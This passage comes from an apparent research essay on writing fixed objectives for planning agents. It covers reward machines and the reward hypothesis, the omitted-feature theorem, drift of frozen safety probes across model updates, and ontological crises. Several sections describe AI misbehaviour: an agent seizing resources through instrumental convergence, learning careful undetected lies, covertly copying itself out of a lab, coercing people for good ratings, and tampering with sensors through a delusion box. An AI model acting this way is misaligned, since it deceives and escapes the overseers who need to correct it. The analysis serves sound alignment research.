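Many everyday rules need this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of bringing coffee only to someone who has asked for it and not yet received it, and serving food only with hands that are still clean. A *reward machine* is a small automaton that stores just enough of the past to make such a reward Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to noisy rewards. Engineers could write a reward machine by hand and put it inside the fixed objective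 module. LeCun's cost takes only a state as input, so without a reward machine the encoder would have to keep track of the relevant history. The reward machine would also need a detector that signals when the hands become dirty.

### What a reward assumes about preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set out the exact conditions under which Sutton's conjecture holds. They start from preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. Four come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

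- *Completeness*: any two options can be compared, even if the verdict is indifference.
- *Transitivity*: preferences don't run in circles.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
- *Continuity*: for any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

These four guarantee a utility for each whole history. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which allows the utility to be built up one step at a time. For a first step *t* followed by a history *h*,

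$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. Putting the same first step in front of two histories can shrink the difference between them but never reverse it. The corridor rule breaks this axiom, since keeping left is better after a left and worse after a right.

LeCun's guardrails violate the independence axiom if engineers write them as limits on expected harm. Suppose the limit is 1. Plan A has an expected harm of 1 and a benefit of 5, and plan B has an expected harm of 2 and a benefit of 10, so the rule allows A and forbids B. Now suppose the agent carries out its chosen plan only if a coin lands heads, and otherwise does nothing. The gamble on A has an expected harm of 0.5 and an expected benefit of 2.5, and the gamble on B has an expected harm of 1 and an expected benefit of 5. The rule allows both gambles, so the agent now prefers B. An agent that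 maximized the expected value of a single reward would not reverse its preference in this way. Some people would take this as a reason to distrust limits on averages. A guardrail that applies to every predicted state avoids this particular reversal.

An engineer may want to rank policies by several rewards, such as one for safety and one for speed. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot reproduce three natural alternatives: putting safety first and using speed only to break ties, maximising speed once safety passes a threshold, and judging each policy by its worst score.

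Risk aversion is also hard to express. For example, Skalse and Abate describe an agent that prefers a certain 5 to a fifty-fifty chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Ordinary utility theory models this preference with a curve that gives less weight to large gains. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can apply such a curve to the total reward across all possible paths. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, so the agent again needs memory. A proposal in the comments under Byrnes's *Reward Function Design* would make AI systems so risk-averse that they prefer a modest, reliable payment to an attempted takeover. Its utility curve is one of those that Skalse and Abate rule out for a reward without memory.

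Skalse and Abate consider instructions about what an agent *could* do, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". The agent need not go back, but it must keep the ability to. For any one environment, engineers can write a reward that has this effect by listing the states from which return is possible. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward does so in every environment, unless the instruction doesn't actually depend on what is possible. Abel and colleagues similarly found that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even though no one reward works in all of them. A manufacturer that ships the same fixed module to a thousand kitchens has this problem. The objective could use a planning agent's world model to work out which states allow a return, but its output would then depend on a trained network, even though its code contained no concept detector.

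These theorems mostly help designers decide what kind of objective to write. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markov reward can always make one chosen policy optimal, provided that the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. But it can't always rank the other policies correctly. They think the ranking matters because real agents seldom find the best policy, and a reward that is right about the best behaviour may be badly wrong about the second best. However, an objective need not be a single memoryless reward. Specialised algorithms already handle many of the goals that such a reward can't express, and *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies.

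The theorems leave out a harder problem, because they take as given preferences over states that somebody has already defined. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself and gets its meaning from the preferences it represents. Byrnes complains, in an exchange under *Reward Function Design*, that mathematical treatments usually skip the step of finding which variables in a learned world model correspond to a human or a shutdown switch. A kitchen robot's designer has to find those variables before any axiom applies.

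### What designers leave out

People also write bad rewards for goals that a reward could express. Abel and colleagues cite a remark by the computer scientist Michael Littman and others about how hard it is to set a sensible penalty for scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

Self-driving cars offer a good test, because most adults know roughly what good driving is. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) developed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 publications, most of them from leading robotics and machine learning venues. It found several recurring kinds of faulty design.

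| Check | What a reviewer asks |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Do bonuses meant as hints, such as one for staying in the centre of the lane, change which behaviour is best? |
| Mismatched preferences | Do people rank two drives one way and the reward the other? |
| Risk tolerance | How likely a crash does the reward accept for the sake of finishing the trip? |
| Loopholes | Can the agent keep collecting reward without doing the job? |
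| Missing attributes | Does the reward ignore something that people care about? |
| Redundant attributes | Does it count the same thing twice? |
| Trial-and-error design | Did the designers adjust the reward until one particular agent behaved well? |
| Incomplete description | Have they left out details, such as the discount factor, that affect what the reward favours? |

Simple arithmetic can show how much risk a reward function tolerates. Suppose a finished trip earns 10, a crash earns −100 and staying parked earns 0. If the probability of a crash is *p*, the expected reward for setting off is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 1/11. Even with a crash penalty that looks severe, a car maximizing this reward would drive rather than stay parked if it crashed on one trip in twelve.

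Other checks are much harder. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive way of validating driving rewards, and calls it impractical to verify by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour in a domain as complex as driving. If eight questions are too many to check for lane changes, a reward for looking after a household will be considerably harder to validate.

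Missing attributes are the most dangerous of these faults for a powerful agent, according to a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2020). In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world, and the objective includes only some of them. More of each attribute is always better, but all of them compete for limited resources. The paper gives conditions under which optimising any such incomplete objective for long enough makes the person's utility arbitrarily low.

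For example, a household robot might divide 10 units of effort between speed, *x*, and care, *y*. The family's utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, so an extra unit of either is worth more to them when they have less of it. The robot's objective includes only speed.

| Speed *x* | Care *y* | Objective | Family's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.01 |

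At first, the family benefits as the robot gets faster. After the halfway point, each further gain in speed harms the family more through lost care than it helps, and the family's utility falls without limit as care approaches zero. The objective's score rises in every row of the table. A designer who tested only the first two rows would conclude that the objective worked.

The result depends on its assumptions. An omitted feature comes to no harm if it doesn't compete for resources, so a robot carrying soup can safely ignore the colour of the wallpaper. The loss is unlimited because the utility is logarithmic, and a utility with a floor would limit it. The robot must also be able to keep optimising without anyone intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better by updating the objective as they go, but this conflicts with the main appeal of a fixed module, which is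 that it never changes.

### LeCun's drives as a test case

LeCun's list of candidate drives includes low energy reserves, pain and curiosity. Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that each of them would give a capable agent a reason to escape human control. People might forget to recharge it, hurt it or fail to protect it, or run out of interesting things for it to do, so it does better if it can look after itself without asking permission. Byrnes quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". The general idea, that control, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal, is called *instrumental convergence*.

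Suppose a robot's objective assigns a cost of 100 to a flat battery and a cost of 2 to the time and energy needed to get the key to the charging cupboard. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the owners forget to charge the robot over a long weekend, waiting for them has an expected cost of 5. The planner therefore goes for the key, although the objective contains no term for keys, cupboards or power over people.

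LeCun had rejected this sort of worry years earlier in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American essay he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence does not by itself produce a drive to dominate. Humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals competing with each other. Artificial systems did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody builds one in.

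This seems right as a claim about basic drives, and it is a fair answer to films about resentful robots. It doesn't answer Byrnes, because the robot with the key is pursuing a full battery, not dominance. LeCun's own list also restores much of what the essay said was missing, since an agent built to avoid damage and an empty battery has something very like a survival instinct. His later proposal, a guardrail that makes the agent submit to humans, is a better defence if someone can write it.

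Byrnes considers two other replies. The first is to delete the three troublesome drives. He doubts that an agent could learn enough without curiosity, and adds that a useful aim such as designing a better solar cell creates the same incentive. The second is to treat the machines well, as one would a human assistant who also feels hunger and pain. Byrnes answers that human assistants usually have kindness among their drives, and that sociopaths, who lack it, don't become kind when others are kind to them.

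His argument is stronger for more capable agents. A robot arm that plans only a few seconds ahead can't work out how to obtain a key, however heavily its objective penalizes a low battery. The objection becomes serious for an agent that plans far ahead, has a world model that covers human behaviour, and can choose from many actions, which is the kind of agent LeCun hopes to build.

LeCun also lists social drives, which should have the opposite effect. To make them concrete, Byrnes considers having people label video frames from the robot's cameras for company, interaction, praise, joy and pain. A network trained on the labels would then supply a score to the intrinsic cost. He imagines an AI that straps people into beds and keeps them on a heroin drip, so that they deliriously praise and thank it without end. The network would give this scene top scores for company, interaction, praise and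 joy, and a zero for pain.

The network's output for this scene may be correct, at least according to its training labels. A planner that learns to fool the detector is a separate problem. The five terms omit freedom, health and everything else that makes the scene horrifying, which is the missing-feature problem that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. An engineer could add a penalty for restraints, but the planner would then look for the best outcome under six terms, and the engineer would have to identify the next missing term.

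### Punishing lies and punishing discovery

A reward function can punish only the lies it detects, which makes even a seemingly easy value like honesty difficult to write down. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares subtracting points for lying with subtracting points for getting caught lying. The second rule is plainly a bad idea, but in practice the two are the same.

Suppose an agent gains 3 points by lying and loses 10 if people detect the lie. If *c* is the chance of detection, the lie is worth 3 − 10*c* points on average. That is −2 for a clumsy lie that people catch half the time and +2 for a careful one that they catch one time in ten, so training on these rewards discourages clumsy lies and encourages careful ones. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the break-even chance of detection from 30 per cent to 3 per cent. Fewer lies then earn a positive reward on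 average, but those that do are the hardest to detect.

Byrnes thinks this flaw affects nearly every reward function in the literature, because nearly all are "behaviorist", meaning they ignore the agent's thoughts. He expects an agent trained this way to break rules in small, deniable ways at first, find that this works, and eventually treat undetected rule-breaking as generally good. In his worst case, the agent cooperates while people are watching but secretly looks for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather money and power. He applies the same argument to future language models if most of their ability comes from reinforcement learning.

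This prediction about how learning generalises could be wrong. An agent that learns a general rule against lying early on might never try enough careful lies to discover that lying works. But Byrnes reasonably argues that a designer can't count on this, because every undetected lie the agent does try will teach it that lying works.

It is less clear whether LeCun's design has the flaw. His intrinsic cost scores imagined states, and an agent planning a lie has to represent somewhere that what it will say is false. A cost term that detected this would penalise the lie even if nobody found out. But people would have to train the detector, and they can label only the lies they know about. It might learn to recognise lying in general or only the kinds of lies that people discover.

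### Kindness as an existence proof

The most hopeful argument for a hand-written objective is that most humans end up with some compassion and respect for norms. If Byrnes is right that innate drives act as the brain's reward function, then at least one reward function sometimes produces kindness in a very capable learner. If researchers could find out how it works, engineers would have a starting point for writing an objective.

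Byrnes suggests two ingredients. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that the friend is suffering. *Approval reward* makes it pleasant to be admired by people one looks up to. Both respond to thoughts as well as events, through the thought assessors. For example, someone who realises an hour later that a puzzling remark was a compliment gets approval reward at that moment, from the thought alone.

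Byrnes illustrates the difference with a story in which Omega, an all-powerful being, offers to buy his wife a bubble tea if he presses a button that destroys a distant planet of happy, peaceful aliens. Nobody would ever find out. He still refuses, because thinking about the aliens' suffering is itself as unpleasant as stubbing a toe. An agent with a behaviorist reward would not be penalized for the thought.

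Compassion for absent people lasts in the same way as fear of an unseen spider. Byrnes supposes that the brain's learned model of other people updates only when hard-wired cues, such as faces and voices, show that someone is present.

Approval reward produces pride. People can imagine at any moment how they would look to their friends, and Byrnes guesses that some do this 10,000 times a day, with a small reward each time. He thinks this matters for safety because people feel pride in what they are doing now. Wanting to impress a friend tomorrow leads to planning and perhaps to deception, whereas pride in keeping a promise gives a person a reason to keep it today.

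Byrnes draws a similar distinction for machines. An AI that wants humans to end up in control could seize power now and hand it back in a century, but doing so would violate a preference for humans to *remain* in control. No ranking of final states can capture this second preference, because it is about the whole course of events. In the terms of the formal results, it requires an objective that has memory and probably also depends on what people are still able to do.

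Human social drives have also led people to treat others badly. In one of Byrnes's examples, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels proud of wearing them, and feels proud again when he mocks a stranger for wearing skinny jeans. The same mechanism would reward cruelty in a group that admired cruelty. Sympathy can fail to extend to outsiders, as Byrnes hints in the subtitle of his post on it, "from compassion to dehumanization". An AI with similar drives might learn to sympathize with other AIs but not with humans.

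The existence proof also doesn't guarantee that the same approach would work in a machine. Byrnes grants that making a kind person may take a human body, a human community and a childhood at human speed, none of which developers could easily provide to a machine. He also says that too much or too little of almost any of the drives leaves a person badly disturbed, and that he wouldn't know how to find the right strengths except by experiment. He returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*.

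### Rewards that adapt to the user

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton propose a different way to avoid having to write everything down. They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own interaction with the world, and they want rewards to come from measurable consequences instead of people's advance judgements of what an agent plans to do. A fitness agent might take its reward from heart rate, sleep and steps walked, and a language-teaching agent might use exam results.

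Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine such signals according to the user's stated goal, so that nobody has to choose the formula for each user by hand. The network would adjust the combination when the user reports being satisfied or unhappy. They argue that this could also correct dangerous mistakes. For example, if an agent began turning everything into paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the planet.

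Having people update the objective whenever it turns out to be incomplete addresses the omitted-feature theorem directly, but it also gives up the fixed objective module. The heart-rate monitor stays the same, but a trained network sets the weight given to its reading, and that network keeps changing.

Byrnes calls the proposal's treatment of reward functions cursory and flawed, though he says that having one at all puts Silver and Sutton ahead of most of their field. He objects that once human feedback is part of the reward, an agent can raise its score by controlling the feedback. His example in *Reward Function Design* is an AI that kidnaps people's families to force them to give it good ratings. He also doubts that corrections will arrive in time. Feedback after a mistake can teach an agent not to repeat it, but people may be unable to correct an agent that has already copied itself out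 of the laboratory or edited its own reward function.

Silver and Sutton's scheme looks reasonable for errors that a user can notice and reverse. If a fitness assistant keeps telling a user to run on a sprained ankle, she will complain, and the assistant can learn from that. If it instead keeps her happy with flattering heart-rate figures, she has no reason to complain, and her satisfaction trains it to continue.

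## What happens to a fixed objective when the world model changes

Imagine that engineers had solved the problem of writing the objective, and had a function *U* that scores every latent state as a careful person would. They install it in a robot and forbid any change to it. With *x* for the sensor data and θ for the encoder's parameters, the robot then pursues

$$J_\theta(x) = U(\mathrm{Enc}_\theta(x))$$

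Only *U* is fixed in this formula. Learning keeps changing θ, so the same kitchen in front of the same camera can get a different score next year, just as the robot arm's score changed when its temperature and noise entries swapped places. This is the gap in LeCun's design that confused Byrnes.

### A rotation that prediction training ignores

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect. The first entry of the latent state records *p*, how much pain anyone in the kitchen is in, and the second records *q*, how cluttered the worktop is. *U* is a cost equal to the first entry. Further training then rotates the latent space by 60 degrees:

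$$s' = Rs, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.87 \\ -0.87 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U(s') = 0.5\,p + 0.87\,q$$

*U* still reads the first entry, which now holds half of the pain signal and most of the clutter signal. The robot can put a hot pan on the floor, where it will burn the toddler, or squeeze it onto the worktop.

| Plan | Pain *p* | Clutter *q* | Cost before | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
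| Pan on the floor | 1 | 0 | 1 | **0.5** |
| Pan on the worktop | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0.87 |

The planner chooses the worktop before the rotation and the floor after it. The ranking of these two plans reverses once the angle passes 45 degrees. At 90 degrees the cost no longer depends on pain, and at 180 degrees more pain lowers the cost.

If the predictor rotates along with the encoder, the world model predicts as well as it did before, because each prediction error is the old error multiplied by the rotation *R*, which doesn't change its length. Whether training resists the rotation depends on the loss, the error measure that training reduces.

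| Training loss | Is the rotation free? |
|---|---|
| Squared error between predicted and observed latent states | Yes |
| Absolute error, entry by entry | No: an error of (1, 0) costs 1 before the rotation and 1.37 after it. Swapping two entries is free |
| VICReg's terms for spread and redundancy | Yes, if the entries are uncorrelated and vary equally |
| Reconstruction of the image | Yes, if the decoder can undo the rotation |
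| Reward and value prediction | Yes, if the output networks can undo it |
| Squared penalty on the weights of linear layers | Yes |
| Labels attached to one particular entry | No |

Whether VICReg penalizes the rotation depends on the variances. If pain has a variance of 4 and clutter a variance of 1, the rotation creates a covariance of magnitude 1.3 between the two entries, which the loss penalizes. If both variances are 1, the covariance is zero at every angle. Also, only some network designs permit rotations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists the changes that leave a certain type of transformer (the kind of network behind language models) the same in every observable respect. They include a rotation of the main vector that its layers pass along. A network that sets negative entries of that vector to zero would not permit this rotation, since the result would depend on the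 axes.

A reward head or decoder can adapt to the rotation because training corrects its errors. The fixed objective is not trained, so a rotation that is harmless to every trained part can still ruin it. The damage can be greater in a larger space. After a random rotation of a 512-entry latent state, an axis typically carries about 1/√512, or 4 per cent, of its old signal.

But a free rotation is only one that nothing prevents, and training could in principle leave the axes where they were.

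### How far real networks drift

Researchers can measure this with a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that detects some property from a network's activations. They freeze the probe, train the network further and test the probe again. The frozen probe closely resembles a fixed objective, though nearly all the measurements come from language models and none from the world model of a planning agent. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

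McCann used a more elaborate reader, a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an internal state as a short list of features and rebuilds the state from that list. The score is explained variance, where 1 is a perfect rebuild and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. An autoencoder trained on the final checkpoint (saved copy) of Pythia-70m, a small language model, scored 0.91 on that checkpoint. The score of an autoencoder frozen at training step 3,000 fell to −0.86 by step 143,000, and applying a single fitted rotation raised it to 0.73.

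The size of that rotation gives an average angle. McCann measured its distance from no rotation at all as 16.81, and for a rotation *R* in *d* dimensions

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,R}{d} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{16.81^2}{1024} \approx 0.72$$

The left-hand side is the average share of its old signal that an axis keeps, and 0.72 corresponds to a turn of about 44 degrees. This measurement comes from one layer of one small model, and step 3,000 is very early in training. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000 of training a toy transformer, a frozen autoencoder still scored 0.90 to 0.95 without correction.

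Read-outs can also fail quickly. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that they fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps in all three runs. The information was still in the model, because a map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of old and new states restored the read-outs. A rotation alone recovered only about half of what was lost, and the rest required some stretching and mixing of directions. The experiments used small transformers, so the speed may differ in large ones.

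For larger models, the results depend on the update and the concept. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models, of 2 and 7 billion parameters, to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data, and the difference between unsafe requests and safe ones that look unsafe. After fine-tuning (a short round of further training), probes lost at least 0.05 AUC in 43 to 54 per cent of tests and ended below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable, in about 14 per cent. Quantization, which stores the same weights less precisely, caused a loss of at least 0.05 in only 1 to 3 per cent of tests. Probes for personal data had large losses in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for unsafe requests. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions retrained how the models handle personal data, which may explain part of the gap. New probes trained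 on the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of what the frozen ones had lost, so most of the loss was again due to drift.

A more reassuring result comes from Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Four base models each had two successors, a chat model and a model trained on another system's written reasoning. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC of the frozen probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If a rotation by θ is the only change, and the two classes form equal round clouds, a probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them. Tsatsos converts separation *d*′ into AUC with

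$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(d'/\sqrt{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a probe that starts at 0.93, a 30-degree turn lowers the AUC to about 0.90, and a 60-degree turn lowers it to 0.77. The measured probes mostly did better than this rule, probably because part of the turn was in directions they do not read. The prompts for these tests came from XSTest, the collection behind the most stable of Duan's four probes, so the good result may reflect an unusually stable concept.

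AUC also overstates how well a frozen objective holds up, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A cost term that the robot adds to other costs must also be the right size, and a guardrail needs the right threshold. Tsatsos applied the same probes, at their default threshold, to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of them on the base models and 38 to 68 per cent on the reasoning models. A guardrail built on such a probe would have started blocking a larger share of these harmless requests, even though its code stayed the same and its AUC hardly changed.

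Fine-tuning appears to disturb a model's internal coordinates less than a long training run does. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) joined the lower layers of a model before fine-tuning to the upper layers of the same model after fine-tuning, and vice versa, without altering the internal state passed between them. A large rotation between the two versions would have made the upper layers useless, but every hybrid produced fluent text. The hybrids also performed close to the originals on a control task, judging whether factual statements were true. However, when the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, some hybrids fell outside the range of both originals. An agent that keeps learning while in use may change more like a model in a long training run than like one fine-tuned once.

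Some read-outs do keep working through long stretches of training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe that predicts a model's performance on benchmark questions. A version trained on the Apertus-8B checkpoint at step 400,000 still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. That is a modest score for something as broad as general performance, and another probe design in the same study dropped from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

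Engineers who monitor drift with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between two networks, would miss the kitchen robot's 60-degree turn. CKA ignores rotations by design, so the turn would score a perfect 1. A low CKA therefore means that more than the coordinates has changed. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports a CKA of only 0.40 between an image model before and after fine-tuning. A feature dictionary from the original model effectively stopped working on the fine-tuned one, and the model had changed which features it used.

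A read-out's score can also fall because the network's beliefs have changed. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained language models on invented documents to give them false beliefs. Frozen truth probes then got worse at separating real things from fictional ones. Their AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 in Qwen3-14B, but only to 0.82 in the larger Llama-3.3-70B. However, the training had also raised the probability Qwen3-14B gave to the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, being real from 3 to 53 per cent. Some of the probes' errors may therefore be accurate readings of a mistaken model. Even with stable coordinates, a robot could still burn the toddler if further training had taught it that she was a doll.

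### When the old categories disappear

Training a new probe repairs drift because the concept still exists somewhere in the network. An ontology shift is harder to repair because the model replaces its categories, and the variable that the objective refers to may have no single counterpart among the new ones.

The kitchen robot's early model might have one entry for pain because, in every situation it has met, injury and distress went together. After a year in a hospital it represents injury *i* and distress *d* separately. Any cost of the form

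$$U_w = w\,i + (1-w)\,d$$

agrees with the old cost on every old situation, where *i* = *d*, whatever the value of *w*. For a patient under anaesthetic, with *i* = 1 and *d* = 0, the cost is *w*. The original objective therefore leaves the badness of surgery anywhere between 0 and 1, and engineers can't settle it by looking harder for the old pain entry. Somebody has to decide what the objective was supposed to be about.

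This problem is usually called an ontological crisis, a name from Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In one of his examples, an agent that has learned classical physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as separate objects, which would leave the goal undefined. De Blanc proposed using a map φ from new states to old ones, so that a new state *s* gets the utility of the old state it maps to, *U*(φ(*s*)). If φ maps *s* to several old states with different probabilities, the utility of *s* is the average of their utilities, weighted by probability.

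He looks for φ by comparing how the two models behave. Each model has a finite set of states, a table *T*ˣ for every action *x* that gives the chances of moving between states, and a table *A* that gives the chances of each sensor reading. A second map, ψ, runs from old states to new ones. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the state into the old model with φ, apply the action there and translate the result back with ψ. If the maps are good, the answer matches the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution is from another, and searches for the φ and ψ that minimise

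$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (His printed formula has extra factors in the last two terms that don't fit the sizes of the tables, so this version follows his description in words.)

He tested the method on a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, and it wants to stand at the right end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns there are five squares. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, found the map in the second column below. The last column shows the same map applied to a different goal.

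| New square | Old square it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation of de Blanc's own goal is what most people would want, since the agent walks to the end of the longer corridor. It is less clear whether the translation of the other goal is right, because the old third square was both two steps from the left end and one step from the right end, and these are now different squares. The map gives more weight to the square next to the right end. If the goal was to stand at a charger two steps from the left end, the agent will wait in the wrong place.

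De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. A model with thirty yes-or-no features has about a billion states, and φ would need about a billion billion entries. The search also gets stuck in local optima, and the method assumes the agent's sensors and motors stay the same.

The method's other weakness, which a faster computer would not fix, is that it relies only on the structure of the models. If two states have interchangeable transitions and sensor readings, swapping them in the map does not change its score. For a robot with poor sensors, a person who suffers in silence and one who is content could be such a pair, although the difference between them matters greatly. φ must also give each new state probabilities over the old states that add up to 1. So even if the old category was a mistake with no real counterpart, the method still returns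 a utility, and the agent acts on it.

### Sensors or the model

An engineer could try to avoid this problem by connecting the objective directly to raw sensors, such as a microphone, whose output format stays the same as the encoder learns. De Blanc rejects this option because a sensor signal is only a proxy for the outside events that people care about, and the agent may manipulate the signal.

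Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made that worry precise in 2011 with a thought experiment called the delusion box, which Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sets out in detail. The box sits between the world and the agent's sensors and can replace any observation with one that the agent chooses. An agent whose observations include its reward can use the box to receive the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Without the box, it earns some lower average *r*. If *P* is the agent's estimate of the chance that the box exists, then

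$$v_{\text{box}} \ge P, \qquad v_{\text{no box}} \le rP + (1 - P)$$

With *r* = 0.8, the box is certain to look better once *P* exceeds 1/1.2, or about 0.83. An agent that explores can raise its estimate that high if the box is really there. Ring and Orseau argue that agents that seek a goal defined on their observations, or try to predict their observations correctly, would also use the box. An agent that seeks knowledge would not consistently use it. Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs.

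Hibbard's own remedy is to compute utility from what the agent infers about the world. He gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight while he writes. He believes that they are resting in the kitchen, cares whether that is true, and would gain nothing from a film of happy dogs. In the formal version, the agent first picks the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations. It then averages utility over the internal histories *z* that this program might have gone through:

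$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q'), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

Here ρ is each program's initial plausibility. The household robot's objective, for example, assigns a penalty of 10 when a toddler is in pain, and the toddler is crying. If the objective is computed from the microphone's signal, unplugging the microphone lowers the penalty from 10 to 0. If it is computed from the world model, the robot's record of unplugging the microphone explains the silence. The probability of pain stays at, say, 0.9 and the expected penalty at 9, so the robot gains almost nothing by unplugging it. Hibbard demonstrates the idea on two small examples but doesn't prove it for a broad class of agents.

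The model-based objective provides this protection, but it depends on *q*, which nobody knows when the agent is built. Hibbard accepts that the designer can only supply specifications, such as a person's name, address and photographs, for the agent to match against structures in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. He also thinks that an agent in the real world should usually keep learning its model after it starts work. Each new *q* may then have different internal variables, so the agent has to match the specifications again. A photograph of the toddler might match one structure in the current model and three in a later one.

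Training the world model doesn't change the input to an objective that reads raw sensor data, but that data can stop reflecting the state of the world. An objective that reads the world model can refer to things in the world, but its input changes whenever the model learns. LeCun's intrinsic cost reads the world model, while Byrnes's steering subsystem takes both kinds of input.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that this is more than an engineering problem, and called it the pointers problem. He argued that people's values are about latent variables in their own models of the world, which they infer and never observe directly. A parent wants their toddler to be safe, for example, but can only infer safety from what they observe. Another mind could predict every observation at least as well using a model with no variable for safety. An objective defined in terms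 of safety would then refer to nothing in that model. Wentworth also gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. That person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and it is unclear what a machine whose accurate model contains no ghosts should do on that person's behalf.

The argument shows that a machine's model may lack the human variable, but not how often this will happen. Two systems that learn about the same world may find many of the same categories useful, a hope Wentworth has himself explored. McCann's comparison of separately trained copies of Pythia-70m gives it partial support. Before any correction, at most 8 per cent of the features in one copy's dictionary had a match in another copy that responded to inputs in much the same way (a correlation above 0.5). After a fitted rotation, the share rose to between 15 and 51 per cent, depending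 on the layer. About half or more of the features still had no close match, even though the networks had the same design and similar training, which is about the easiest case. Even a high overall match rate would not be enough for a fixed objective, because it needs the particular few features that its terms refer to.

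## Ways to keep a fixed objective attached to a changing model

Engineers can freeze the part of the model that the objective takes as input, or let the model change and reconnect the objective afterwards. Both approaches work for some concepts. Concepts such as human pain are the hardest, because no instrument measures them and a better model may divide them up differently.

### Freezing the encoder

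The simplest remedy is to stop training the encoder once the objective works, as the DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC teams did. The latent space then can't rotate. If *E*₀ is the frozen encoder, *U* the objective, and *x* and *x*′ two situations, the cost of this remedy is easy to state:

$$E_0(x) = E_0(x') \;\Rightarrow\; U(E_0(x)) = U(E_0(x'))$$

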